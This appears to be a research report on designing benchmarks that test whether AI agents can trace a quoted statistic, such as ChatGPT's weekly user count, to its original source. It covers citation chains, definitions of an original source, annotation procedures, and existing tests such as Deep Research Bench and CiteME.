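# Benchmarking whether AI agents can trace a quoted statistic to its original source

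## Why published figures are hard to trace, and what is being tested

Source tracing means finding the original source of a claim, the publication that did not take it from any earlier one. Journalists, analysts and scholars do this when they find a figure and want to know who produced it, when, and how it was counted. Researchers now also give this task to AI agents. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing a search to run or a page to read and taking in the result, until it gives an answer. It receives a claim from a secondary page, such as a company's user count in a news story, and must return the original source. A page whose writer took the claim from somewhere else is a relay, and the series of relays from the starting page back to the original source is a citation chain.

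### One figure followed back

In October 2025, many outlets reported that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. This figure is relatively easy to trace because it is recent and OpenAI wanted it publicized.

A reader might find the figure in Tech.eu's news story *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (7 October 2025). The headline uses the industry term "weekly active users" and credits Sam Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI. But the story quotes Altman as saying that "more than 800 million people now use ChatGPT every week", so the unit is users in the headline and people in the quotation. Most readers can ignore the difference, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what OpenAI counted.

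Tech.eu took the quotation from Altman's keynote at DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference, held in San Francisco on 6 October, so the next source back is a live speech. The blogger Willison (2025), writing from the audience in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, noted "800m+ weekly ChatGPT users" at 10:12 a.m. That entry may well be one of the first written appearances of the figure, but it is secondhand, since Willison was writing down what Altman said. The two reports also differ on another figure from the speech. Altman compared the present with 2023, and for that year Tech.eu quotes "about 300 million tokens per minute" (tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), while Willison has 200 million. Both describe the same passage, and one would need the recording to tell which is right.

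OpenAI's web page for the event (OpenAI, 2025) lists "800M+ weekly ChatGPT users", alongside 4 million developers and 6 billion tokens a minute, but doesn't date the count or define a user. On the day of the speech, OpenAI also published a product announcement, *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025), in which it promised developers a way to reach "over 800 million ChatGPT users". OpenAI itself dropped the word "weekly", so the company had published the same number in three wordings.

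OpenAI published a definition of active users almost nine months after the speech, in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Its charts of growth by region count users as active if they sent a message in the seven days before the start of a month, and exclude anyone under 18 and countries where ChatGPT does not operate. The same rule may lie behind the 800 million, but nothing on the October pages connects the two. An earlier post, OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives 700 million weekly active users while presenting a study of consumer plans only, so it is unclear whether that figure includes business customers. Quartz, reporting on the study, called the 700 million "accounts". OpenAI has acknowledged that it may count one person twice if they use several devices or email addresses, so people, users and accounts are not quite interchangeable.

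The trail therefore ends at OpenAI on 6 October 2025, with the publisher known and the unit still undefined.

### What gets in the way

Few chains are this short. Writers often credit the page they read, which may itself be repeating the figure from elsewhere. For example, Ukrainska Pravda's *Sam Altman said ChatGPT reached 800 million weekly active users* (2025) names TechCrunch, an American technology news site, as its source. A reader who follows that credit reaches a second news story and has to decide again whether to stop. Sometimes stopping at a news story is correct. In mid-2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) put ChatGPT close to 1 billion weekly users and credited The Information, a news outlet that had reported on figures OpenAI shared internally. If those figures stayed internal, The Information published them first, even though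 OpenAI did the counting.

Numbers also change as writers copy them. ChatGPT's weekly user count went from 700 million to 800 million in two months, but VOI's *ChatGPT Reaches 800 Million Weekly Active Users* (2025) reported the increase as "100 new users". Constellation Research's *OpenAI sets SDKs for app integrations, agentic AI building blocks* gives the correct user count but reports 8 billion tokens a minute instead of OpenAI's 6 billion. A story on the site ShiftDelete.Net, *ChatGPT Reaches 800 Million Weekly Users* (2025), keeps the 6 billion but calls them "transactions". Such errors make the original figure harder to find, because an agent that searches for the exact altered phrase will tend to find the page with the error, and any copies of it, rather than the original.

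A figure's time period and scope are just as easy to lose. In February 2025 OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told the broadcaster CNBC that the company had 400 million users. PYMNTS's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap Says Company Reaches 400 Million Weekly Active Users* has "weekly" in the headline but "monthly" in the first sentence. Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces 400 Million Weekly Active Users For its Products*, based on the same interview, adds that the number "presumably" covers all of OpenAI's services and not ChatGPT alone. A tracer who has only these two stories cannot be sure whether the original figure counted weekly or monthly users, or whether it covered only ChatGPT.

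Sorting the results by date and taking the oldest page that has the number gives the wrong answer for the 800 million. In April 2025, six months before the conference, Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman says ‘10% of the world now uses our systems’*, reported for Fortune on an interview in which Altman said that "something like 10% of the world uses our systems a lot". The story converts this to approximately 800 million users. That is a different claim from the one being traced, because Altman was speaking loosely about all of OpenAI's systems and gave no weekly or monthly period. The figure also doesn't fit the company's own series, which according to Tech.eu stood at 500 million in March and was heading for 700 million in August.

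Web pages also change. OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT apps now includes an update from November 2025 and a notice at the top about where to find current material. A stored copy of the conference site (OpenAI, 2025) is an invitation that lists a $650 registration fee and a deadline of 30 July, but no user figure. An agent that retrieves this copy has found the right company and event but not the statistic. If the original page disappears, only the sources that repeated its figures still point to it.

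The last difficulty grows with the popularity of the claim. A search for the October figure returns many pages that agree, but this shows only that the reporters understood Altman in much the same way. It adds no evidence for the count, because every page relies on the same company's word. When readers or other writers mistake such repetition for independent confirmation, it is usually called circular reporting. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) illustrates this with an invented subject, Veramoor. Every page gives its founding date as 1204, and the chain of sources ends at one anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. The paper notes that the date might be correct, but the number of pages repeating it is not evidence that it is.

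People, too, tend to mistake repetition for validity, and Jiao and colleagues cite psychological work on this illusory-truth effect. They also cite an argument by Sperber and colleagues that a widely shared belief carries extra weight only if its holders came to it independently. Jiao and colleagues also cite research in which expert fact-checkers leave the page they are on and look for the common origin of a repeated claim, rather than counting how many times they have seen it.

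### Two user counts in the scholarly literature

Reference lists in academic papers seem to help only partly with tracing a statistic, judging by the record of an older ChatGPT figure.

The figure is the 100 million users that ChatGPT reportedly reached two months after its launch in November 2022. Micro Center's *This Week in AI* (2025) puts it next to a remark by analysts at the bank UBS, as reported by Reuters. The paper *Can Grammarly and ChatGPT accelerate language change* (2025) cites Reuters and keeps the qualifications that the number is an estimate ("according to estimations") and that it refers to monthly active users. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) also cites Reuters but omits both qualifications, stating that ChatGPT "gained 100 million active users by January 2023". In the Fortune story, Nolan keeps "monthly" but gives no source and doesn't indicate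 that the number is an estimate.

Omitting "monthly" matters because there is a second 100 million figure for ChatGPT. At DevDay in 2023, Altman said ChatGPT had 100 million *weekly* users. That is a larger claim than 100 million monthly users, and it came from the company rather than from outside estimates. Once someone repeating either figure shortens it to "100 million users in 2023", there are two defensible original sources, and a reader would need the missing word to tell which one is correct.

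A second paper, *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (December 2024), states, "Currently, ChatGPT has 180.5 million users," but gives no source with the figure. It also doesn't specify a period, so the users could be weekly, monthly, or everyone who ever opened an account. Nolan gives 300 million weekly active users for the same month, so 180.5 million was far too low as a count of current users. The figure is most likely an older one that came to be described as current, but a reader can't check this from the sentence. Later writers can still cite the review as a scholarly source for the figure, even though it doesn't show where the figure came from.

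### Truth, support and origin

Three questions about a published figure are easy to confuse: whether it is true, whether the page cited for it supports it, and where it first appeared. Any one of them can have a good answer even when the other two have none.

Nobody outside OpenAI can readily establish whether the 800 million figure is true, because the company holds the usage data. Checking whether a page supports the figure is much easier, since it takes only the claim and that page. The Tech.eu story supports "more than 800 million weekly users". OpenAI's own announcement of ChatGPT apps does not quite support it, because it lacks the word "weekly", so a relay supports the claim better than a page from the company that made it. Origin is a historical question, and false claims have origins too. The "100 new users" figure in the VOI story is clearly a mistake, but the page still supports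 it and may also be its original source.

*Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025), a set of web research tasks for agents, addresses each of these questions in a different task. In Validate Claim, the agent estimates the probability that a claim is true, for example that a typical ChatGPT query uses at least ten times as much energy as a Google search. Find Number is closer to the question of support, because the agent must return a figure together with a reliable source and the passage that establishes the figure. In Find Original Source, the agent is given a claim and the page it appears on, and must return the web address of the original source and the passage that contains the claim. One example is a statistic that more than 8 in 1,000 users clicked on a phishing link each month in 2024, up 190% on the year before.

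Tracing a claim's origin is related to judging its truth. Bosse and colleagues expect an agent that judges truth to ask whether sources agree because they worked independently or because they repeat one another, which requires some idea of where each got its information. But a good score on tracing origins doesn't show that an agent judges truth well, since it could trace every claim correctly and accept all of them. A good score on supporting answers with citations doesn't show that an agent can trace origins, either. Jiao and colleagues observe that most evaluations of AI citations check whether the cited sources support an answer. An answer can pass that check even if it cites only secondhand sources that repeat the original accurately.

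The main existing test of tracing a claim to its original source is the Find Original Source task, which makes up 11 of the 89 instances in Deep Research Bench, a benchmark by the research company FutureSearch. LaunderBench uses invented claims to test a related skill, whether a model can detect that many pages depend on one source.

An instance is one benchmark question and its accepted answers. Bosse and colleagues write that in Find Original Source, the agent has to trace a claim's history "by citation or by time" and judge whether each page is original or only an "interim reference" to something earlier. The October figure would make a usable instance, with the Tech.eu story as the starting page. An agent might return the recording of the speech, OpenAI's event page, the announcement of ChatGPT apps or Willison's notes from 10:12, so the question's writer would need a rule for which of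 the four to accept.

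## Deciding which source counts as the original

In the question they give the agent, Bosse and colleagues count a page as original when the information "cannot be traced back to another URL", meaning one that the page links to or drew on.

They count the Reuters article announcing a recent Ukrainian advance as original, but not a blog post about the advance. If Reuters reports that the US has announced something, however, the original is probably the announcement on a government website. Reuters learned the news from someone else in both cases, and the difference is whether that source had already published it online. If an officer tells a Reuters reporter about an advance by telephone, there is no earlier URL, so the Reuters article is the original. The rule therefore identifies the first web page to report the news, which may not come from the first person who knew it.

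Bosse and colleagues also include an awkward parenthesis in their Reuters example, counting as original the Reuters article "and whatever website the blog author likely got it from", directly or indirectly. Taken literally, this includes a news site that copied Reuters if the blogger read the copy, although the definition one sentence earlier excludes that site. They may have been thinking of a blogger who relied on another outlet with its own reporter. Two annotators could easily label the copying site differently.

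The question also includes instructions on how to answer. For a published paper, the agent should return the DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers register for each article, if possible. A preprint, which is a manuscript that its authors post before a journal accepts it, may not have one. An agent that cannot find the original source should report failure and leave the answer empty.

### The propaganda story

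The paper's appendix includes one complete question of this type. The starting page is a story in the Economic Times, an Indian newspaper, and the claim is that AI-generated propaganda is "almost as effective and persuasive as real propaganda", according to researchers who studied more than 8,000 US adults. Bosse and colleagues don't list the question's accepted answers, but their rule can be applied to the pages an agent is likely to find.

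LatestLY, Udayavani, Deccan Herald and The Tribune all relay the same news agency story. LatestLY, an Indian news site, dates its version 25 February 2024 and credits it to the Press Trust of India (PTI). The first sentence of that version matches the claim word for word. Udayavani (2024) and Deccan Herald (2024) both ran the story under the headline *AI-generated propaganda as effective as original propaganda, finds new study*, which drops the word "almost". Deccan Herald's copy is timed at 4:08 a.m. and Udayavani's at 9:16 a.m., but this shows only that Deccan Herald posted the agency's text sooner. An editor at The Tribune seems to have corrected the grammar, since its copy has "a team of researchers has found" where the others have "have found". An agent that searches for the exact sentence could miss The Tribune's copy without losing anything useful.

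PTI's reporter appears to have worked from a press release, *High persuasiveness of propaganda written by AI* (2024), dated 20 February. Both texts use identical wording to describe a false claim about Saudi funding for a wall on the US-Mexico border, and that wording is not in the study. But the PTI story also quotes whole sentences from the study, so the reporter probably had both documents.

The study is *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* by Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), which the journal PNAS Nexus published on the same day as the press release. In December 2021, the researchers surveyed 8,221 US adults about claims taken from six real propaganda articles. Of the respondents who had read no article on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the propagandists' main point, compared with 47.4% of those who read the real propaganda and 43.5% of those who read a version by GPT-3, an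 OpenAI language model. The "almost" in the claim refers to the gap of 3.9 percentage points between the last two groups. The finding is the researchers' own, and they cite no earlier publication for it, so the natural answer is the article's DOI.

Some wrong answers are tempting because they come from the original researchers or their institutions. Goldstein's research center at Georgetown University has a page for the study, *How Persuasive is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), but it only summarizes the result and links to the full text. *AI Generated Propaganda* (2024), a Stanford HAI policy brief that came out six months later, includes the words "We conducted an experiment with U.S. respondents". An agent could mistake that for the first report, although the same passage names the earlier paper.

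An agent may also choose a wrong source because it is older. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Can AI Write Persuasive Propaganda?* (2023), the announcement of an April 2023 talk, gave the main finding ten months before the journal did, but not the number of respondents. In June, a reporter for Washington Monthly (2023) wrote about the talk and included the number, "more than 8,000". An agent that sorted these pages by date and took the first with both the finding and the sample size would return the magazine article. But the reporter got the information from the researchers, and nothing suggests that PTI got it from the magazine.

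The June article could still help an agent because it names two of the authors and the paper's working title, which was also the talk's title. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (January 2023) had already cited the study under that title as a working paper. The authors changed the title before publication, so an agent searching for the old one would have to recognize the study under its new name.

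### First in time, producer or data

"The original source" of a number could mean at least three things: the first publication to report it, the body that produced it, or the dataset it comes from. People who keep formal records of where information comes from treat these as separate facts. *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026), a paper on databases that store facts as linked statements, describes provenance as a set of notes on who asserted a statement, which source it derives from, when and how someone produced it, and under what conditions it holds.

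For the propaganda claim, Goldstein and four colleagues produced the number and set it out in full in their journal article. They deposited their data and code in the Harvard Dataverse, an online archive, and the article links to the deposit. This is a problem for the rule as written, because the percentages in the article come from the survey responses. An annotator could argue that the relevant information traces back to another URL and that the dataset is the original source. The instruction to return a DOI does not help much, because the deposit has its own DOI.

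It makes more sense to stop at the article, because the 43.5% figure is not in the deposited data. Goldstein and colleagues calculated it by fitting a regression, a statistical model of how agreement varied with the topic and the article read, and then averaging the results with equal weight for each topic. Someone who opened the deposit would have to run the code to see the number. Bosse and colleagues say that the original source is often "a scientific paper or official dataset", and a dataset is a good answer when a statistics office publishes the exact figure in a table.

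Dates mainly help rule pages out, because a page cannot be the source of a statistic that was quoted before the page existed. An agent that knows who produced the statistic knows where to look, but a producer's website can also contain relays, as the Georgetown page shows.

### Provenance as a graph

In *Who said it, and Why?*, Zhang, Ives and Roth (2020) represent the history of a claim as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a source and its statement. An arrow runs from an earlier statement to a later one that it influenced, and the arrows never form a loop. The claim under investigation is at the end, with no arrows leaving it.

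Each arrow has a label for the kind of influence:

- *identical*, if the later source quotes the earlier one
- *paraphrased*, if it makes the same statement in different words
- *textually entailed*, if the earlier statement supports the later one
- *motivated*, if the earlier statement may have prompted the later one, for instance by provoking someone to contradict it.

Zhang and colleagues do not use the graph to define an original source, but it is a short step. Throw away the "motivated" arrows, since they connect statements that may say different things, and call the remaining arrows $E'$. With $V$ as the set of all points, the original sources are

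$$O(q) = \{v \in V : E' \text{ leads from } v \text{ to } q, \text{ and no arrow in } E' \text{ ends at } v\}$$

In the propaganda case, arrows run from the journal article to the press release, from both to the PTI story, and from the PTI story to the Economic Times. Of these four, only the journal article has no incoming arrow. The Washington Monthly story is older, but no arrow leads from it to the claim, so it is not a candidate.

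Zhang and colleagues' own example shows why the "motivated" arrows have to be removed. The fact-checking site Snopes traced a false rumor that Facebook would soon charge its users to National Report, a fake news site. Zhang and colleagues take from that site the statement that Facebook "could cease to exist" unless it dealt with its rising costs. That statement may have set off the rumor, but it does not mention a fee. They also quote a passage saying that National Report published a fictitious article in September 2014 about a charge of $2.99 a month, so National Report looks like the original source of the $2.99 claim. A website is the original source of particular statements, so an annotator has to check which one the question is about.

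The label "textually entailed" is too broad for tracing statistics. "8,221 respondents" entails "more than 8,000", and a reader would call that the same claim, rounded. But two official figures also entail their ratio, even if nobody has published it before. *TROVE* (2025), a test in which models match sentences to their source sentences, has finer labels that separate copying, paraphrase and summary from inference and fusion. A newly calculated ratio would probably belong with the last two.

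Missing arrows are a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues extract the sources that a text mentions and leave the influence of uncited sources to future work. A page with no incoming arrow may therefore be the origin, or it may repeat the statistic without crediting its source. Jiao and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in LaunderBench by writing the pages themselves. In each set of pages with a single origin, only the origin cites nothing. On the real web, the accounting review that reported 180.5 million ChatGPT users also cited no source for the number, but its writers probably didn't count the users themselves.

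### Where the targets diverge

The table shows how the three possible targets differ in eight kinds of case. Bosse and colleagues' rule determines the target in some of these cases and leaves others to the annotator.

| Case | First publication in time | Body that produced the claim | Underlying data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken remark | Often notes by someone in the room | The speaker or their organization | Often unpublished |
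| Earnings call and later filing | The call, or a press release just before it | The company | The company's accounts |
| Preprint and journal version | The preprint | The authors, in both versions | The authors' data, if they share it |
| Revised figure | The first release | The statistics office, in both releases | A table that may show only the new figure |
| Syndicated copies | Whichever outlet posted first | The agency, or the source it reported on | Whatever that source used |
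| Paywalled report | The report, or a free announcement of it | The research firm | The firm's private data |
| Journalist's calculation | The news story | The journalist | An official table |
| No findable origin | The oldest surviving page | Unknown | Unknown |

When a statistic comes from a spoken remark, the source that counts as the original can change after the event. A blogger's notes may be the only available record for an hour, until the organizer posts a recording. The recording is the better answer even though it appeared later, because it contains the remark itself and the blogger may have misheard it. By this standard, a recording of the speech would be the best source for the claim that ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users.

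Suppose an executive says on an earnings call, where executives present results to investors, that a service has 40 million subscribers, and the company's regulatory filing gives the same figure a week later. Both figures come from the company's internal accounts and neither document copies the other, so it is reasonable to accept either the call or the filing as the original source. If the filing instead gives 39.6 million, or defines a subscriber more narrowly, a news story's figure of "40 million" probably came from the call.

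For papers, the rule and the DOI instruction can conflict. A strict tracer would stop at the preprint, since the journal version develops from it, but an agent that follows the instruction would return the journal's DOI. The date of the starting page also matters. If a question began from the June 2023 magazine story instead of the Economic Times, the reporter could not have taken the number from the PNAS Nexus article, which came out eight months later. Accepting the article would still be sensible, because it presents the same study with the same sample. But if peer review had changed the figure, only the version with the old figure would be right.

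If a statistics office first reports 150,000 new jobs and later corrects this to 110,000, the original source for a claim of 150,000 is still the first release. An agent that returns the corrected table has found the wrong source, even though the table's figure is more accurate. If the office has overwritten the first release, only an archived copy contains the claim. Wikidata, a public database of facts, can keep an old value beside a new one because each statement has its own sources and a rank of preferred, normal or deprecated.

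Syndicated copies are easier to handle. If the agency was reporting on a study, as PTI was, the agent still has to trace the statistic to the study, so the order of the copies doesn't matter. If the agency did its own reporting, its story is the original, and any complete copy contains the same text. The agency's own page is the best answer, but many agencies sell their stories to newspapers and don't put them all on a public site.

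A statistic from a firm's paywalled report still originates in that report, but the answer is hard to check because an agent may be able to read only the firm's free announcement. The announcement is strictly a relay, even though it comes from the same firm, and a question writer who has not read the report cannot be sure it contains the figure. Such a claim is probably best left out of a test unless someone on the team can open the report.

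A journalist who calculates a number becomes its original source. For example, Fortune calculated approximately 800 million users from Altman's "10% of the world", so the user count traces to Fortune, although the percentage traces to Altman. Similarly, a reporter who divides one column of an official table by another is the original source of the ratio. A fact-checker would want the table as evidence, but it doesn't contain the ratio. Rounding a number or converting miles to kilometers doesn't make the writer its original source, because the writer adds no information and makes no choice of method.

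In the last case, it is hard to tell a bad origin from a missing one. The origins in LaunderBench include an anonymous guess on a forum, a blogger's hunch, an unsourced wiki edit, an article from a content farm (a site that mass-produces pages to attract search traffic), and satire that later writers took as fact. All of these are original sources, even though they are poor evidence. "Not found" is the right answer when the trail ends at a page whose writer seems to have taken the figure from somewhere else. Nobody can prove that an origin doesn't exist, so this answer always depends on how hard the annotators looked.

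### A procedure for two annotators

The procedure below is this report's own proposal. It starts from Bosse and colleagues' rule and adds choices for the cases above. Nobody has yet measured how often annotators agree when they use it.

1. Write down the claim with its number, unit, population and time period, exactly as the question gives them.
2. Find the page from which the starting page's writer took the claim. Use links, named sources and shared wording, and ignore pages that are newer than the starting page. Then do the same from the page you have found, and continue until you find nothing earlier.
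3. Go back a step only if the earlier page makes the same claim, allowing for paraphrase, rounding and conversion of units. If a writer had to combine figures or choose a method to get the number, stop at that writer's page.
4. If the claim began as speech, accept the recording or official transcript, whenever it appeared. If there is neither, accept the earliest account by someone who heard the remark.
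5. If the same author or organization published the claim more than once, accept every version that contains the figure as stated, including later ones, but leave out summaries that point to a fuller publication. Give the DOI for a published paper.
6. If the last page gives no source, accept it only if there is some sign that its writer produced the claim, such as a description of the count, an interview the writer conducted or an admission of guessing. Otherwise answer "not found".
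7. Discard the claim if neither annotator can read the passage that is supposed to contain it.

Each annotator should work alone and note the page and the step at which they stopped. If their answers differ, they can compare those notes to see whether one of them missed a page or they read a step differently.

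## Choosing the claims and working out the correct answers

Bosse and colleagues took about 40% of the instances in Deep Research Bench from research that FutureSearch does for clients. About 25% came from in-depth research already published by others, such as the research group Epoch AI's data on AI models or analyses by the consulting firm Deloitte. For these instances, the test blocks the page that contains the answer, so the agent has to reproduce the result without it. Bosse and colleagues invented the other 35% and considered them representative of real research, with perhaps one exception.

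Questions from client work are realistic, and their answers are probably careful because someone paid for them. But their subjects skew toward whatever the clients do. FutureSearch's forerunner to the benchmark used the kind of tasks that are routine in finance and consulting (Mühlbacher, Bosse and Phillips, 2024, *Towards a Realistic Long-Term Benchmark for Open-Web Research Agents*).

For source tracing, fact-checks are the obvious published research to borrow. Snopes, for example, traced a rumor about a Facebook fee to a fake news site. A designer could use that conclusion as the answer and hide the Snopes page, but would also have to hide every page that repeats the finding. Blocking pages also doesn't work on commercial products that search the live web themselves. Bosse and colleagues could run those products on only 66 of their 89 instances.

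Invented questions let the designer control the difficulty, but they carry a risk specific to this task. The designer may be tempted to start from an interesting study, find a news story about it and ask for the study. Because they believe they know the answer from the start, they may never check whether the study took the number from somewhere else.

Bosse and colleagues don't say how many of the 11 source-tracing instances came from clients. Each instance accounts for about 9 percentage points of a model's source-tracing score. By June 2026, FutureSearch's leaderboard covered 169 tasks. It doesn't break them down by type, but if the proportions had stayed the same, about 21 would be source tracing.

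### What makes a claim hard to trace

A longer citation chain gives an agent more chances to stop early. If it takes the right step 90% of the time, it will get through three steps 73% of the time and six steps 53% of the time. This calculation overstates the effect of length, because agents can skip steps. An agent that reads that researchers tested AI propaganda on 8,000 US adults can search for the study directly and never open the press release. A designer should therefore record both the number of steps and whether one good search from the starting page finds the original source. An agent probably has to follow the chain page by page if a writer garbled the number or dropped the researchers' names.

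How difficult a claim is to trace depends less on how many pages repeat it than on how much those pages look like the original source. Fifty newspaper copies of an agency story are easy to recognize as news, and some may link to the study. An agent is much more likely to be misled by a summary on the researchers' own website, or by a similar figure with a different definition, such as ChatGPT's 100 million weekly users when the claim is about monthly users. Bosse and colleagues describe the problem of similar figures in their Find Number task, where agents encounter credible-looking numbers that are out of date or count something slightly different. One way to estimate the difficulty is to run the most obvious search and count the wrong results that contain the claim and could pass for its first report.

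An old claim can be harder to trace because the pages behind it may have moved or disappeared, but a famous old claim is also more likely to be in a model's training data, so the model may recall the source instead of tracing it. A recent claim avoids most of this problem until models with later training cutoffs are released. FutureSearch lists training cutoffs, the dates at which models' knowledge ends, from about June 2025 to May 2026 for the models on its forecasting leaderboard. A claim from January 2026 would fall after some of those cutoffs and before others, so a comparison between the models would partly measure when each was trained.

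The records available for tracing a claim depend on its subject. Academic papers have reference lists and permanent identifiers, and statistics offices usually keep dated releases. Company figures are harder to trace, as the example of the 800 million users showed. A test with mostly scientific claims will probably produce higher scores than one with mostly company claims, even if the same agents take both. The mix of subjects is worth reporting, as are scores by subject if there are enough instances.

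Only claims with no findable origin test whether an agent will answer that it can't find the source. The prompt for Find Original Source allows this answer, but Bosse and colleagues don't say whether it is correct for any of the 11 instances. They do say that some Find Number instances have no reliable source. If a benchmark has no claims without a findable origin, an agent loses nothing by always guessing. Including too many rewards an agent for always answering "not found", which would score 30% if 6 of 20 claims had no origin. Including a small share of these claims and scoring them separately avoids both problems.

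The finished test will still tend to be easier than tracing claims on the open web. Annotators keep the claims they could resolve and discard the ones they couldn't, and agents would presumably struggle with the discarded claims too. Designers can at least publish how many claims were discarded and why.

### Answers that come ready-made

A designer can avoid much of this work by choosing a text that already names its source. The designer can then delete the reference and ask a system to restore it.

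*CiteME* (Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2024) uses excerpts from machine learning papers. Each excerpt cites one other paper, and the system must give that paper's title. One example mentions a database of 10,297 papers submitted to a conference, with the citation blanked out. Four graduate students chose the excerpts by hand, and kept an excerpt only if at least two of them judged that it pointed to a single paper, used that paper as evidence and didn't give away its name.

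Press and colleagues had good reason to choose by hand. They took 50 excerpts from each of four earlier datasets that other researchers had compiled automatically, and judged only 21% reasonable. The most common fault was ambiguity, where several papers would have fitted the excerpt.

The final set has 130 excerpts. Twenty experts who had not helped build it found the right paper 69.7% of the time, with at most two minutes per question. An agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could search an academic index and read papers scored 35.3%. The best model score in the paper was 61.3%, from OpenAI's o1-preview. These models are from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what agents can do now.

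In 18% of 50 failures that Press and colleagues examined, the agent read about the correct paper in another paper but returned the one it was reading, so it stopped at the relay instead of going on to the origin.

The CheckThat! lab, a yearly automated fact-checking competition, set a similar problem with social media posts. The organizers planned to collect posts that made a scientific claim and linked to a paper about COVID-19, then remove the links (Alam, 2025). The version described in *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 4 on Scientific Web Discourse* (Hafid, Kartal and colleagues, 2025) had 15,699 posts and 7,718 candidate papers. One post puts the effectiveness of Pfizer's vaccine against the Delta variant at 90% and AstraZeneca's at 70%. The abstract of the right paper gives 88.0% and 67.0%, so a search for the post's exact numbers would miss it.

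Systems return a ranked list, and the organizers score it by mean reciprocal rank over the first five places:

$$\text{MRR@5} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of posts and $r_i$ is the position of the correct paper for post $i$. First place scores 1, second place 0.5 and fifth place 0.2, and a paper outside the top five scores 0. The best of 30 teams reached 0.68 in 2025, compared with 0.43 for a standard keyword search. With that score, the best system could have put the correct paper first for anywhere from 36% of posts, if it was second for all the others, to 68%, if it was never in places two to five. An agent that has to give a single answer gets no credit for second place, so its score is not comparable with these.

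The lab repeated the task in 2026 with posts in English, German and French. The top team on its *Task 1* leaderboard averaged 0.763 over the three languages and scored 0.782 in English. The improvement on 0.68 may be real, but *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for a newly annotated English test set, so the two years' scores come from different questions. The winning entry, described in *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026* (Schreieder, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026), retrieves candidate papers in several stages and adds a verification step when it reorders them. It was built to search a fixed collection, which is a much narrower task than deciding where on the web to look.

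Hafid and colleagues' test is closer to source tracing than most fact-checking tests, because the correct answer is the one paper that a claim most likely came from. By contrast, *The ClimateCheck Dataset* (Abu Ahmad, Usmanova and Rehm, 2025) links each climate claim to between one and seventeen relevant abstracts. Those abstracts can help someone judge whether the claim is true, but the links don't identify where it came from.

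However, a ready-made answer is the source a writer cited, which may be a relay. For example, the accounting review says ChatGPT has 180.5 million users. If a later paper cites the review for that figure, a CiteME-style question built on that paper would have the review as its correct answer, and an agent that found where the number came from would be marked wrong. Press and colleagues require the cited paper to provide evidence for the statement, which should remove some of these cases, but a paper can state a number clearly without having produced it.

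These tests also leave out most of what makes a statistic on the open web hard to trace. Every question has an answer, which is always an academic paper, and the agent never has to work through speeches, press releases or deleted pages to find it. The CheckThat! candidates are few enough for a system to compare them all with each post, and Press and colleagues excluded search results newer than the paper the excerpt came from, which eliminated many of the relays. A good score shows that a system can recognize a paper from a loose description, which is only part of tracing a source.

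### Working out an answer by hand

Bosse and colleagues say that skilled people carefully worked out the correct answers, but don't say how many people looked at each claim or how often they agreed. The steps below are one reasonable way to work them out.

1. Two annotators apply the stopping rule separately, without seeing any agent's answer.
2. Each records the whole chain. For every page this means the address, the date, the sentence with the claim, the source it credits and a saved copy. They also list the searches that found nothing.
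3. A third person gets the proposed answer and tries to beat it by finding an earlier publication. They search for the figure in rounded form, in other units and in other languages, look through the producer's older pages and check web archives. The time limit is the same for every claim.
4. The team writes the accepted list, with every address at which the accepted document appears, such as the DOI, the journal's page and a copy in a university repository. They also keep a list of tempting wrong pages, with a reason for each.
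5. Someone rechecks the instance before each new round of testing, and whenever several agents return the same page that isn't on the list. If the list changes, the team rescores every model on the new version.

The last step matters because agents may search more widely than the annotators did. When several agents agree on an unlisted page, they may all have mistaken the same relay for the original source, or they may have found a source the annotators missed. A person has to check the page, preferably without knowing which model would benefit.

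CiteME offers some evidence that a second annotator is worth the money. Press and colleagues asked five more experts to answer questions that others had already attempted. The two experts on each question gave the same answer 71% of the time, and at least one was right 93% of the time. If each expert had a 69.7% chance of being right and their mistakes were unrelated, at least one would be right 91% of the time, so the second expert seems to have caught about as many mistakes as one could hope for. But Press and colleagues already knew the right answers. For a statistic on the open web, someone has to decide which annotator is right when the two disagree.

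No procedure can prove that an earlier source doesn't exist. One earlier page is enough to overturn an answer, but any number of failed searches leaves open the possibility that the next one would have succeeded. The searches do make an earlier source less likely. Suppose there is a probability $h$ that one exists, and that a searcher would find it with probability $d$. After $k$ independent searches that find nothing, the probability that it exists is

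$$\frac{h(1-d)^k}{h(1-d)^k + (1-h)}$$

With $h = 0.3$ and $d = 0.7$, this falls to 11% after one search, 4% after two and 1% after three, but it never reaches zero. These inputs are illustrative, and assuming independence is optimistic because annotators who use the same search engine tend to miss the same sources. If the earlier source is a printed report or a deleted page that no archive saved, $d$ is zero and the probability stays at 30% however many people search.

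Evidence that the writer produced the claim, such as the propaganda study's account of its own survey, supports an answer better than another search that finds no earlier source. An answer is much weaker if its only support is that the page is the oldest anyone found. It would be sensible to mark the two kinds of answer differently in the answer key and to date the weaker kind ("earliest found as of 5 December 2026").

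Some errors will remain. Bosse and colleagues estimate that a perfect agent would score roughly 0.8 on their benchmark, because of subjective judgments, possible mistakes in the answers and the use of judge models in grading. This is their impression across all eight task types, and they give no separate estimate for source tracing.

### Remembered answers and private questions

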